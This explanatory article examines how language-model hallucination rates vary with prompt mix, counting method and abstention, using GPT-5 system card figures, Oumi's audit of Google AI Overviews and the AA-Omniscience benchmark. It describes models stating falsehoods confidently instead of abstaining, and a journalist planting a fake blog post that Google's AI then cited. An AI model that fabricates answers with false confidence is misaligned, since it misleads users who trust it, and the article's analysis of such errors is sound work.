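# Hallucination rates on hard test prompts and in ordinary use

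## What the two rates measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent, confident tone as true ones. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, and a hallucination rate measures how often they occur. The rate depends heavily on what people ask, so a model can have a high rate on a test of deliberately difficult questions and a low rate in ordinary use.

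OpenAI reported several hallucination rates for GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of a model it released in August 2025 and has since replaced. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on its safety tests at release, gives a rate of 40% on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, with web access off. With browsing on, 4.8% of the model's responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations contained a major factual error, according to the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. Another chart in the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gives a rate of 1.0% of factual claims in biographies the model wrote. The three rates differ in the questions asked, the tools the model had, what counts as an error, and what the errors are a percentage of, such as responses or claims.

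A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls hallucinations "plausible falsehoods". The definition here also includes unsupported statements because, as *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, points out, a statement can be true and still have no basis in the document that a model is supposed to be summarizing. A model that abstains, by declining to answer or saying it does not know, is not hallucinating.

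### An average over prompts

Every rate of this kind is an average over some collection of prompts, the messages that people or testers send to a model. The prompt distribution is the mix: which kinds of prompt are in the collection, and what share each has. If μ(c) is the share of prompt c, and e(c) is the probability that the model errs when it receives c, then

rate = Σ μ(c) × e(c),

where the sum runs over all prompts. Kalai and colleagues use the same sum, spelled out over each wrong response to each prompt. The model fixes e(c), together with its settings and tools. The tester chooses μ(c).

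Suppose that 98 of every 100 prompts people send are easy and two are hard, and that a model makes errors on 1% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Its error rate in ordinary use is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 1.8%. The same model would have an error rate of 20.5% on a test split evenly between easy and hard prompts, and 40% on a test of only hard ones. Hard prompts are 2% of ordinary use but produce about 45% of the errors there.

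The 1.8% is a usage rate, the expected error rate over the prompts people send. The 40% is an elicited rate, the error rate on prompts that testers chose because a model was likely to fail on them. Converting one into the other requires reweighting, which means recomputing a test's average with each kind of prompt weighted by its share of real use.

Most benchmarks weight every question equally. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats equal weighting as a choice of distribution, one that may poorly match the difficulty of the intended use. Equal weighting also ignores how often each kind of request occurs. As *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes, a 1% failure rate in a rare category of request has a very different overall effect from the same rate in a common one.

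There is a statistical reason to expect elicited rates to be higher than rates in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, should get arbitrary facts wrong at about the rate at which such facts appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because the text repeats it many times. So to the extent that people ask mostly about things that others have written about at length, the most common prompts are also the ones the model is unlikely to get wrong. A test built around obscure facts consists largely of prompts the model is likely to get wrong.

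The error probability e(c) also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests, including false-premise prompts, which assume something untrue. Models fabricated an answer on 14% of prompts that misspelled the name of a real software package and on 5% of those that altered a classic problem. Presenting a request as documentation instead of as a question changed the rate by 21 percentage points, with a wide interval of 8 to 34. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur in every phrasing. A test that uses only one wording of each question counts both kinds of error the same way.

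Usage rates are ambiguous too, because they depend on whose prompts are counted. Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers submit their own prompts and vote on the answers, comes closer to real use than a fixed exam does, but *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes that its mix of prompts reflects the site's visitors. Production traffic, the conversations users have with a deployed product, is the natural source for a usage rate, but the resulting rate describes only that product during the period measured.

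A test's label is a poor guide to which rate it measures. OpenAI describes its Production Benchmarks, a set of safety tests, as both representative of production data and more challenging by design. When OpenAI added mental-health conversations to the set, it built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

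### Hard averages and worst cases

Elicited rates and usage rates are both averages, even when the test prompts are hard. The worst case is instead the highest error probability found on any prompt or kind of prompt.

A model that always fails on 40 of 100 questions and never on the other 60 gets 40% wrong on average, and so does a model that fails on each question 40% of the time. But the highest error rate on any single question is 100% for the first model and 40% for the second. Some prompts have an error probability near 100% even though they don't look difficult. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten independent trials.

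Averages over easy questions also hide weak spots. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on repeated attempts across a family of four related prompts.

Testers can observe only the largest value among the prompts they tried, not the maximum over all possible prompts, and that value tends to rise as they try more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of this kind for harmful outputs, such as instructions for producing chlorine gas. The paper samples many answers to each query to estimate the probability that the query produces the behavior, and calls the largest probability among n queries the worst-query risk. A test of 100 queries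 reaches roughly the top 1% of the distribution, while a product that handles billions of queries a day reaches much further into the tail.

The difference between a maximum and an average also explains how hallucination can be both inevitable and rare. Earlier theorists proved that any language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and also prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucinating can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Both results can be true because an infinite set of inputs can have almost no probability of occurring. For example, there are infinitely many possible prompts longer than a million words, but people almost never send one. The second theorem shows what is possible in principle,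 but doesn't establish how close any existing model has come.

### Questions, claims and responses

Using the formula requires deciding what to count. For short questions with one answer each, the main difficulty is how to count abstentions. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 Thinking Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5 Thinking, answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Its error rate is therefore 26% of the questions submitted, or 54% of the questions it attempted (26 out of 48). *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes error per submitted question from error among answered questions and relates them through coverage, the share of questions answered. Here, multiplying 48% coverage by 54% error among answered questions gives the 26% error per submitted question,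 which a model can lower by answering fewer questions.

Because longer responses contain many statements, their error rates can use two more denominators. The claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that are wrong, and the response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one wrong claim. Someone has to split the text into claims and decide which ones can be checked, and Belikova and Rykov warn that results under different splitting rules are not interchangeable.

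Suppose that 1% of claims are wrong and every response has ten claims. If errors are independent, the probability that a response has no errors is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. The same responses therefore have an error rate of 1% if we count wrong claims and about 9.6% if we count responses with at least one error.

That calculation assumes errors are independent. If they cluster, the response-level rate is lower, because a second error in the same response doesn't add to the number of responses with errors. Suppose 100 such responses contain 1,000 claims and ten errors. If each error is in a different response, 10% of responses contain an error. If the errors come in pairs, 5% do, and if all ten are in one response, only 1% do.

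Studies differ on how strongly errors cluster. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one, and the ratio grew with model size. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found weaker clustering in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The correlation between errors in neighboring claims was about 0.1 in its biographies, and it vanished for claims further apart. Planting a false date in the first sentence did not make the rest of the biography less accurate.

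In the example above, a correlation of 0.1 between neighbors would lower the 9.6% only slightly, to about 8.7%. Clustering between responses probably matters most, because some topics are harder than others, but both studies largely set it aside. Chakrabarti compared only mixed responses to control for the difficulty of the topic, and Zhao and colleagues measured each response's errors against that response's own average. If one response in ten concerns an obscure subject on which 10% of claims are wrong, and the other nine contain no errors, the claim-level rate is still 1% but the response-level rate falls to 6.5%.

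Longer answers, by contrast, raise the response-level rate. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of its claims were correct at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500 words. They attribute most of the decline to the model running out of facts it has learned well. A long answer therefore has more claims that could be wrong and a higher chance of error on each, so the response-level rate rises faster than the word count alone would suggest.

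Two rates can also count errors of different severity. The GPT-5 card reports that, on the ChatGPT prompts, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims contained a minor or major error and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. The two figures are similar by coincidence, since they are defined differently. If errors occurred independently in 4.5% of claims, with about seven and a half claims per response, nearly 30% of responses would contain at least one error, major or minor.

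### From responses to people

A usage rate is an average over prompts, so people who send more prompts count for more. Suppose one of ten users sends 910 prompts, mostly routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other nine send ten harder prompts each, with an error rate of 5%. The usage rate is 0.9%, but the average of the ten users' individual rates is 4.6%, and nine of them have a rate more than five times the usage rate. It would be wrong to say that the typical user sees an error in 0.9% of answers, because no one in the group has that rate.

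Then there is repetition. If each response has probability p of containing an error, and errors in different responses are independent, the chance of meeting at least one error in n responses is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this comes to about 63%. A person who asks three questions a day reaches 100 questions in about five weeks. Jones and colleagues use a more general version, called aggregate risk, in which each query has its own probability of producing the problem. They multiply the chances that each response is free of the problem and subtract the product from one.

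The 63% figure falls when error rates differ between users, for the same reason that clustering lowers the response-level rate. If half the users have a 2% error rate and the other half have a rate of zero, the average is still 1%. But after 100 responses each, 87% of the first half and nobody in the second half would have met an error, which is 43% of all users. A published average of 1% could describe either this population or one in which every user has a 1% error rate. The formula also counts errors that users don't notice.

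### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

Whether a dataset can show anything about how often errors occur depends on how the errors got into it. Belikova and Rykov call this property provenance and sort benchmarks by it.

To gather natural data, researchers collect what a model produced while doing its intended task and then look for hallucinations, without deciding in advance which errors should occur. This is the only kind of data whose raw error share can serve as an estimate of a usage rate, and only for the model, task and mix of prompts sampled. Error rates vary a good deal between models and settings, and rare kinds of error may hardly appear.

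Semi-natural data contains real model errors, produced under conditions that researchers chose to make errors more likely. PsiloQA, for example, asks questions while withholding the text needed to answer them, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that are likely to trigger failures. The share of errors in such a set is called an elicited rate. It can be used to rank models under the same conditions or to show which conditions cause errors. Estimating how often errors occur in real use also requires knowing how often those conditions arise there.

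In synthetic datasets, researchers add the errors themselves. FAVA-Bench inserts controlled factual mistakes into text, and HADES alters passages from existing sources. Such sets are useful for checking whether a detector catches a particular type of mistake, because their builders know where each one is and can balance the types. The builders also choose what proportion of passages contain an error, so that proportion doesn't measure how often any model hallucinates.

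## Google's AI Overviews and the one-in-ten error figure

Google's AI Overviews are summaries, written by one of the company's Gemini models, that appear above the ordinary links on a search results page. In April 2026 The New York Times reported that they were accurate about nine times out of ten. The article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, drew on tests that the AI start-up Oumi ran at the Times's request. Oumi entered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions into Google Search in two rounds. In October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, 85% of the Overviews gave the right answer. In February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3, 91% did.

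The sourcing got worse over the same months. The share of correct Overviews that were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages did not fully support them, rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures imply that about 54% of all Overviews were both correct and fully supported in October and about 40% in February, close to Oumi's own February figure of 39%. The 56% is a share of correct answers, not of searches as TechSpot reported, and equals about 51% of all Overviews.

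Much of the coverage led with an extrapolation from the accuracy figure: tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

### How Oumi graded the Overviews

Oumi's software opened a browser, typed in each question and expanded the Overview. If no Overview appeared, it tried again several times, waiting a minute before each attempt. A text-recognition model turned a screenshot of the Overview into text, and the software downloaded the linked passages. GPT-5 then compared the Overview with SimpleQA's reference answer, while HallOumi++, a checking model that Oumi built, judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence of the Overview.

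The correctness grade covers only the answer to the question. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an Overview that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age at death, that Overview counts as correct. The share of Overviews containing any false statement could therefore be higher than 9%. The support grade covers every claim, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole Overview count as ungrounded. So longer Overviews are more likely to be ungrounded, which may explain part of the rise from 37% to 56%.

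Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another (quoted in Ortiz, 2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*). The objection applies less to grading whether an answer is correct than to judging whether a source supports it. Comparing an answer with a reference answer is much easier than finding the answer, and when OpenAI's researchers read 300 grades that a ChatGPT model had given on SimpleQA, they disagreed with two. Judging whether a passage supports a sentence takes more interpretation. Oumi reports a hand check of HallOumi on 25 accurate Overviews, with no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but that is a small sample for such a widely repeated figure.

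The comparison between the two rounds is more reliable than either score alone. Oumi used the same questions both times, so most faults in the questions affect October and February alike. It compared only the questions that had Overviews and usable citations in both rounds, and it does not report how many remained. Even if only 1,000 remained, chance would shift the difference by only about three percentage points either way, and the improvement was six, so Overviews did get better at answering SimpleQA questions that winter. It is less clear that Gemini 3 caused all of the improvement, since Google may have changed other parts of its search system in those four months.

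### Questions that earlier models got wrong

SimpleQA is difficult because of how OpenAI collected its questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. People OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time. Typical examples ask who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, or on what date Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold.

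After writing a question, the trainer looked at answers to it from four OpenAI models and had to write a new question unless at least one answer was wrong. All four models were versions of GPT-4 until near the end of the work, when OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed.

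This procedure excludes any question that all four models answered correctly, which rules out most common knowledge. The finished set was hard, as OpenAI intended. GPT-4o, answering from memory, got 60.8% of the questions wrong, and o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from the same period, got 48.1% wrong.

Oumi's 9% is therefore an elicited rate, but the trainers selected questions that models got wrong from memory, and an Overview draws on web pages. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. A question about an obscure award can be nearly impossible to answer from memory but easy with the right page. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's cleaned-up version of the benchmark, reports near-perfect scores on that version when models can use tools such as web search. According to the Times, Google's own tests of Gemini 3 working alone found incorrect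 information 28% of the time, about three times the rate Oumi measured for Overviews.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* argues that the filter raises the failure rate. That is clearly true for models without web access. The effect on Overviews is harder to predict, because their errors often come from misreading a page that Google has already found. One question asked which river is west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found a tourism site with the answer, the Little River, but the Overview named the Neuse. Another Overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's site, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction. Neither mistake has much to do with whether GPT-4 knew the answer in 2024. We can't tell from the filter alone whether 9% is above or below the error rate on real searches.

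### From 9% to 57 million an hour

The extrapolation starts from Google's figure of more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is based on internal data from January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025). Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. If one in ten gives a wrong answer, there are about 57 million wrong answers an hour, the figure TechSpot published. Using the measured 9% instead of the rounded 10% lowers it to about 51 million.

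Other outlets reported very different totals. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of all searches show an Overview and got 616 million errors a day, or about 26 million an hour. Ars Technica, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026), reported tens of millions per day, while the Times had reported tens of millions per hour. The word "lies" in Slashdot's headline implies an intention to deceive, which an accuracy test doesn't measure.

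The 57 million figure is correct only if every search shows an Overview, every search is a factual question, and real questions are exactly as hard for Google as SimpleQA's.

The first assumption is false. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches entered into Google in March and April 2026 produced an Overview. The second is false too, since people also use Google to find a particular website or check a football score. Even when an Overview appears, the search may have no single correct answer, as when someone wants ways to use up leftover rice. Nobody outside Google has the data to check the third assumption.

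The total depends heavily on the assumptions. The calculations below all start from 571 million searches an hour and are illustrations, not estimates of the true number.

| Searches that show an Overview | Overviews with a wrong answer | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (TechSpot) | 10% | 57 million |
| 50% (Chandler) | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% (share in Xu and colleagues' sample) | 9% | 7 million |
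| 13.7%, with real questions easier than SimpleQA's | 2% | 1.6 million |
| 13.7%, with real questions harder than SimpleQA's | 20% | 16 million |

The highest of these totals is about 36 times the lowest, but even the lowest is more than a million an hour. This gives some support to David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, who told Ortiz that the scale should worry people more than the accuracy rate. At Google's volume, however, almost any error rate produces an alarming total. If Overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches and only 0.1% of them were wrong, there would still be about 78,000 wrong answers an hour. The total is therefore of little use in judging how far to trust the next Overview.

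### Google's objections

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It said that the benchmark contains wrong answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

The first complaint has support. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and from the mismatches with the benchmark's answers they estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. Some questions are ambiguous, some have more than one correct answer, and reputable sources contradict each other on others. Even at 3%, faulty questions would account for a third of February's errors if Overviews gave a defensible answer to every one and GPT-5 marked each answer wrong.

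Google's researchers found a larger problem while building SimpleQA Verified. At one stage, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. Faulty questions are very unlikely to account for all of the 9%, although a 12% share would in principle be enough. Haas and colleagues had already favored questions that leading models got wrong, and questions with wrong reference answers are more likely to survive that kind of selection. At least some of Google's errors were also plainly real. An Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening in May 1986.

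Oumi replied that the choice of test hardly matters because each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified are within about three points of each other. But Haas and colleagues explain that removing bad questions made the benchmark easier, and discarding questions that every leading model got right then made it harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as they corrected and removed questions, then fell to 55.6 when they discarded the easy ones. Because these two changes roughly cancel out, the similar scores don't show that the original's faults are harmless. Errors in the reference answers still leave the comparison between October and February mostly intact, because both rounds used the same answers.

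Evidence also supports Google's second complaint. SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, nearly 3% of the set. Every item is a question, whereas only 7.6% of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues entered were phrased as questions. Maarten Sap, a language-technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid".

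It applies less to Overviews than to searches in general, though. In Xu and colleagues' data, Google shows Overviews on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, so questions make up about 36% of searches with an Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also found that longer queries and questions produced more Overviews, in searches that panel members made in March 2025.

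Switching to Google's preferred benchmark would not make the questions more typical either, because Haas and colleagues deliberately kept the hardest ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), another Google benchmark, includes a set drawn from questions that reflect the interests of many users, but its makers kept only the ones that models found difficult. That set covers more natural topics than SimpleQA, but its average is still an elicited rate.

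### What Google has published

Google could have answered the Times most simply by publishing an error rate for AI Overviews on real searches. Bader pointed out in July 2026 that Google had disputed Oumi's study without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own.

Google has published a rate for real searches, but it measures content policy violations rather than factual errors. Its 2024 blog post *AI Overviews* reported finding a violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed an Overview. These violations involve harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so an Overview with the wrong opening date for a museum would not count. Counting unique queries also gives a search made by a million people the same weight as a search made by one person. Google claimed at the time that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the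 passages it quotes from websites at the top of some results, but 9to5Google noted that Google had shared no data to support this.

In November 2026 Google published a document on attribution and factuality in its AI search features. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) describes it as full of information about how the company selects links.

### Searches that SimpleQA leaves out

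Even if real searches differ from the test questions, they aren't necessarily easier. OpenAI's rules exclude questions whose answers change, questions with disputed answers and anything that happened after 2023, all of which come up in ordinary searches. The Times article opens with an example. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a headline about the late wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. The Overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news article about his death.

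SimpleQA also leaves out topics that someone has deliberately tried to corrupt. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he beat other technology journalists. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited the championship. Google responded that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't make. That is a fair point about how often these errors occur, but someone who does search for a topic a spammer has targeted may still get a false answer.

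Medical searches are the most worrying case, and the evidence on them is mixed. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined results for 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy and called for stronger quality controls. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a later study of medical Overviews, reports that an audit on those topics found basic medical safeguards missing from the vast majority. An answer can lack a safeguard and still be true, so this isn't an error rate. Google says it applies a higher bar for reliable sources to health and financial questions. The trending searches offer some support for that, since 94.8% of the claims in health Overviews were consistent with the cited pages, the highest share of any topic, though only 74 of the Overviews were about health.

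### An independent test on trending searches

Xu and colleagues took their searches from Google Trends, which lists popular or rising search terms, over 40 days. They obtained 7,583 Overviews and split them into individual claims. They had Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, compare each of about 98,000 claims with the full text of the cited pages. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.

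The model classified 11.0% of claims as lacking consistent support. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the fact; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. Only 42% of Overviews had full support for every claim.

Unsupported claims can be true and sources can be wrong, so neither the 11.0% nor the 2.7% measures the share of claims that are false. Xu and colleagues treat the 9.6% of claims that the sources contradict or don't mention as an upper limit on real unfaithfulness to the sources. Their software did not read Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, which Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Weather claims are also hard to check because a forecast page can change after Google writes the Overview and before the researchers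 download the page.

Oumi's figure for unsupported claims in February is much higher, at about a third. The two studies used different questions and different checking models, and they gave those models different amounts of text. Oumi checked claims against only the passages that the links highlighted, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page. A fact three paragraphs below the highlighted passage would count as unsupported in Oumi's study but supported in Xu's. Oumi acknowledges that it can't know exactly what text Gemini received. The rise from 37% to 56% is a good reason to look into how Google attaches sources to its answers, but some of it could have come from a change in which passages Google highlights.

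Trending searches are closer to real use than SimpleQA, but they aren't a sample of what people type into Google. Sports accounted for 51% of them, and the list leaves out the many searches that only a few people make. Xu and colleagues also ran them only from the United States. Estimating the error rate in ordinary use would require checking whether the answers to a random sample of logged searches were true, and outside researchers don't have Google's logs. Sap told Ortiz that harm from wrong health answers is "hard to study unless you know what queries people put into Google".

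## AA-Omniscience: a "hallucination rate" that is not a share of answers

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured its hallucination rate at 86% on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported both that figure and the model's score of 57% correct answers, the highest of any model. The 86% is a share of the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly.

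### How the benchmark works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. They were meant to be ones that only an expert could answer, and the team tried them on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard enough. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case, and another asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

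Models have no web search or other tools. The instructions ask for just the answer, and add that admitting ignorance or asking for more context is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

Correct answers don't appear in the formula at all. This makes it a conditional rate: it measures how often a model answers wrongly, given that it did not answer correctly. The unconditional rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, is

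hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy),

where accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy therefore gives the unconditional rate too.

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, omits the ones that had become too easy, and produces scores that are not directly comparable with those from the original set.

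### From conditional to unconditional rates

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it answered 22% wrongly and left 10% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate is the 22% divided by the 32% it didn't answer correctly, or about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is less accurate, but its hallucination rate is 11%, about a sixth of Fable 5.1's. That rate and its net score of 54 imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly.

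In that pair, the model with the higher hallucination rate also gives more wrong answers, but this isn't always true. The table compares models on the original 6,000 questions.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (November 2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5, high effort (November 2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort (April 2026) | 57% | 86% | 37% |
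| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort (September 2026) | about 62% | 51% | about 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (2026) | 67% | about 73% | 24% |

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is calculated from its accuracy and its net score of 43 on Artificial Analysis's earlier leaderboard. For GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the 51%. The other two figures for GPT-6 Astra assume that its net score at maximum effort was close to the 43 it got at the extra-high setting.

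Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, and Fable 5.1 answered nearly the same share of questions wrongly, yet Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was almost three times as high. Haiku gave no full answer to 62% of the questions, compared with 9% for Fable 5.1, and these questions count in the rate's denominator. The ranking reverses if only right and wrong answers are counted, since about 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 26% of Fable 5.1's.

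The hallucination rate can also rise even as models improve. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell by a quarter, from 49% of all questions to 37%. But abstentions and partial answers fell by half, from about 12% to 6%, so wrong answers became a larger share of the questions not answered correctly.

The unconditional figures are still elicited rates, and hold only for expert questions answered without search. Results also depend heavily on which questions are chosen. When Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. The topics come from fields that account for 44% of US wages, so they are closer to professional work than SimpleQA's questions about awards and album dates. But a field's share of wages doesn't measure how often people ask about it, and professionals ask easy questions too.

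### How the press reported it

Several news outlets explained the rate correctly. In December 2025, VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explained that the model's 91% rate was how often it made up an answer when it didn't know one, not the percentage of all its answers that were wrong. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gave a similar warning about the 86% on April 24. The Decoder rightly read Gemini 3 Pro's 88% as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance, but called it the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which, taken literally, would always be 100%.

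DeepLearning.AI, an education company with a widely read newsletter, got the denominator wrong in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, which defines the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". The article gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the total. The model answered about 41% of the questions wrongly. Another of its articles, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, defines the rate correctly.

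Smaller sites made worse errors. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* claimed that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. It divided the 86% hallucination rate by the 57% accuracy, but the first is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly and the second is a share of all questions. As shares of all questions, 37% of answers were false and 57% were correct, or about 0.65 false answers for every correct one.

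A blog post from June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), carried the description "GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2". It compared GPT-5.5's rate of 86% with 28% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely available weights. The text of the post explains the rate correctly, but readers would probably take the description to mean that GPT-5.5 gives three times as many false answers. That would be true only if the two models were about equally accurate. If GLM-5.2 had answered 30% of the questions correctly, it would have answered about 20% wrongly, and GPT-5.5's share of wrong answers, 37%, would be a little under twice that.

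Low rates can also be misread. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 13, 2026) described that figure as an error floor for any product built on the model. Artificial Analysis lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so the 4.2% figure is probably Argon's. It wouldn't be a floor for either model, because a product that mostly receives easier questions and can search the web could well make errors less often than a model does on this test.

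### "Getting worse" in 2025

An earlier news story also depended on how often models decline to answer. In May 2025, The New York Times reported that hallucinations were getting worse even as AI systems became more powerful. Much of its evidence came from OpenAI's tests of its own o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released that April.

On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures that OpenAI uses to elicit hallucinations, o3 answered 33% wrongly and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. On SimpleQA, o3 answered 51% wrongly, o4-mini 79% and o1 44%. These percentages are shares of all questions, unlike Artificial Analysis's rate, so the newer models gave more false answers than o1 on both tests.

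However, o3 also gave more correct answers than o1 on PersonQA, 59% against 47%. The system card for o3 and o4-mini explained that o3 made more claims, both accurate and inaccurate. By subtraction, o1 left about 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 about 8%. Under the AA-Omniscience formula, o1's rate would have been about 30% and o3's about 80%. The explanation for o4-mini was different. It is a smaller model that knows less, and it answered only 36% of the questions correctly.

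The rise was therefore real on two hard tests without web access, and it came largely from one company's models attempting to answer more often. It was weak evidence about errors in ordinary use, which neither test measured.

Later models showed that the trend could reverse quickly. Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with GPT-5 Thinking Mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered about as many correctly but only 26% wrongly, because it abstained much more often.

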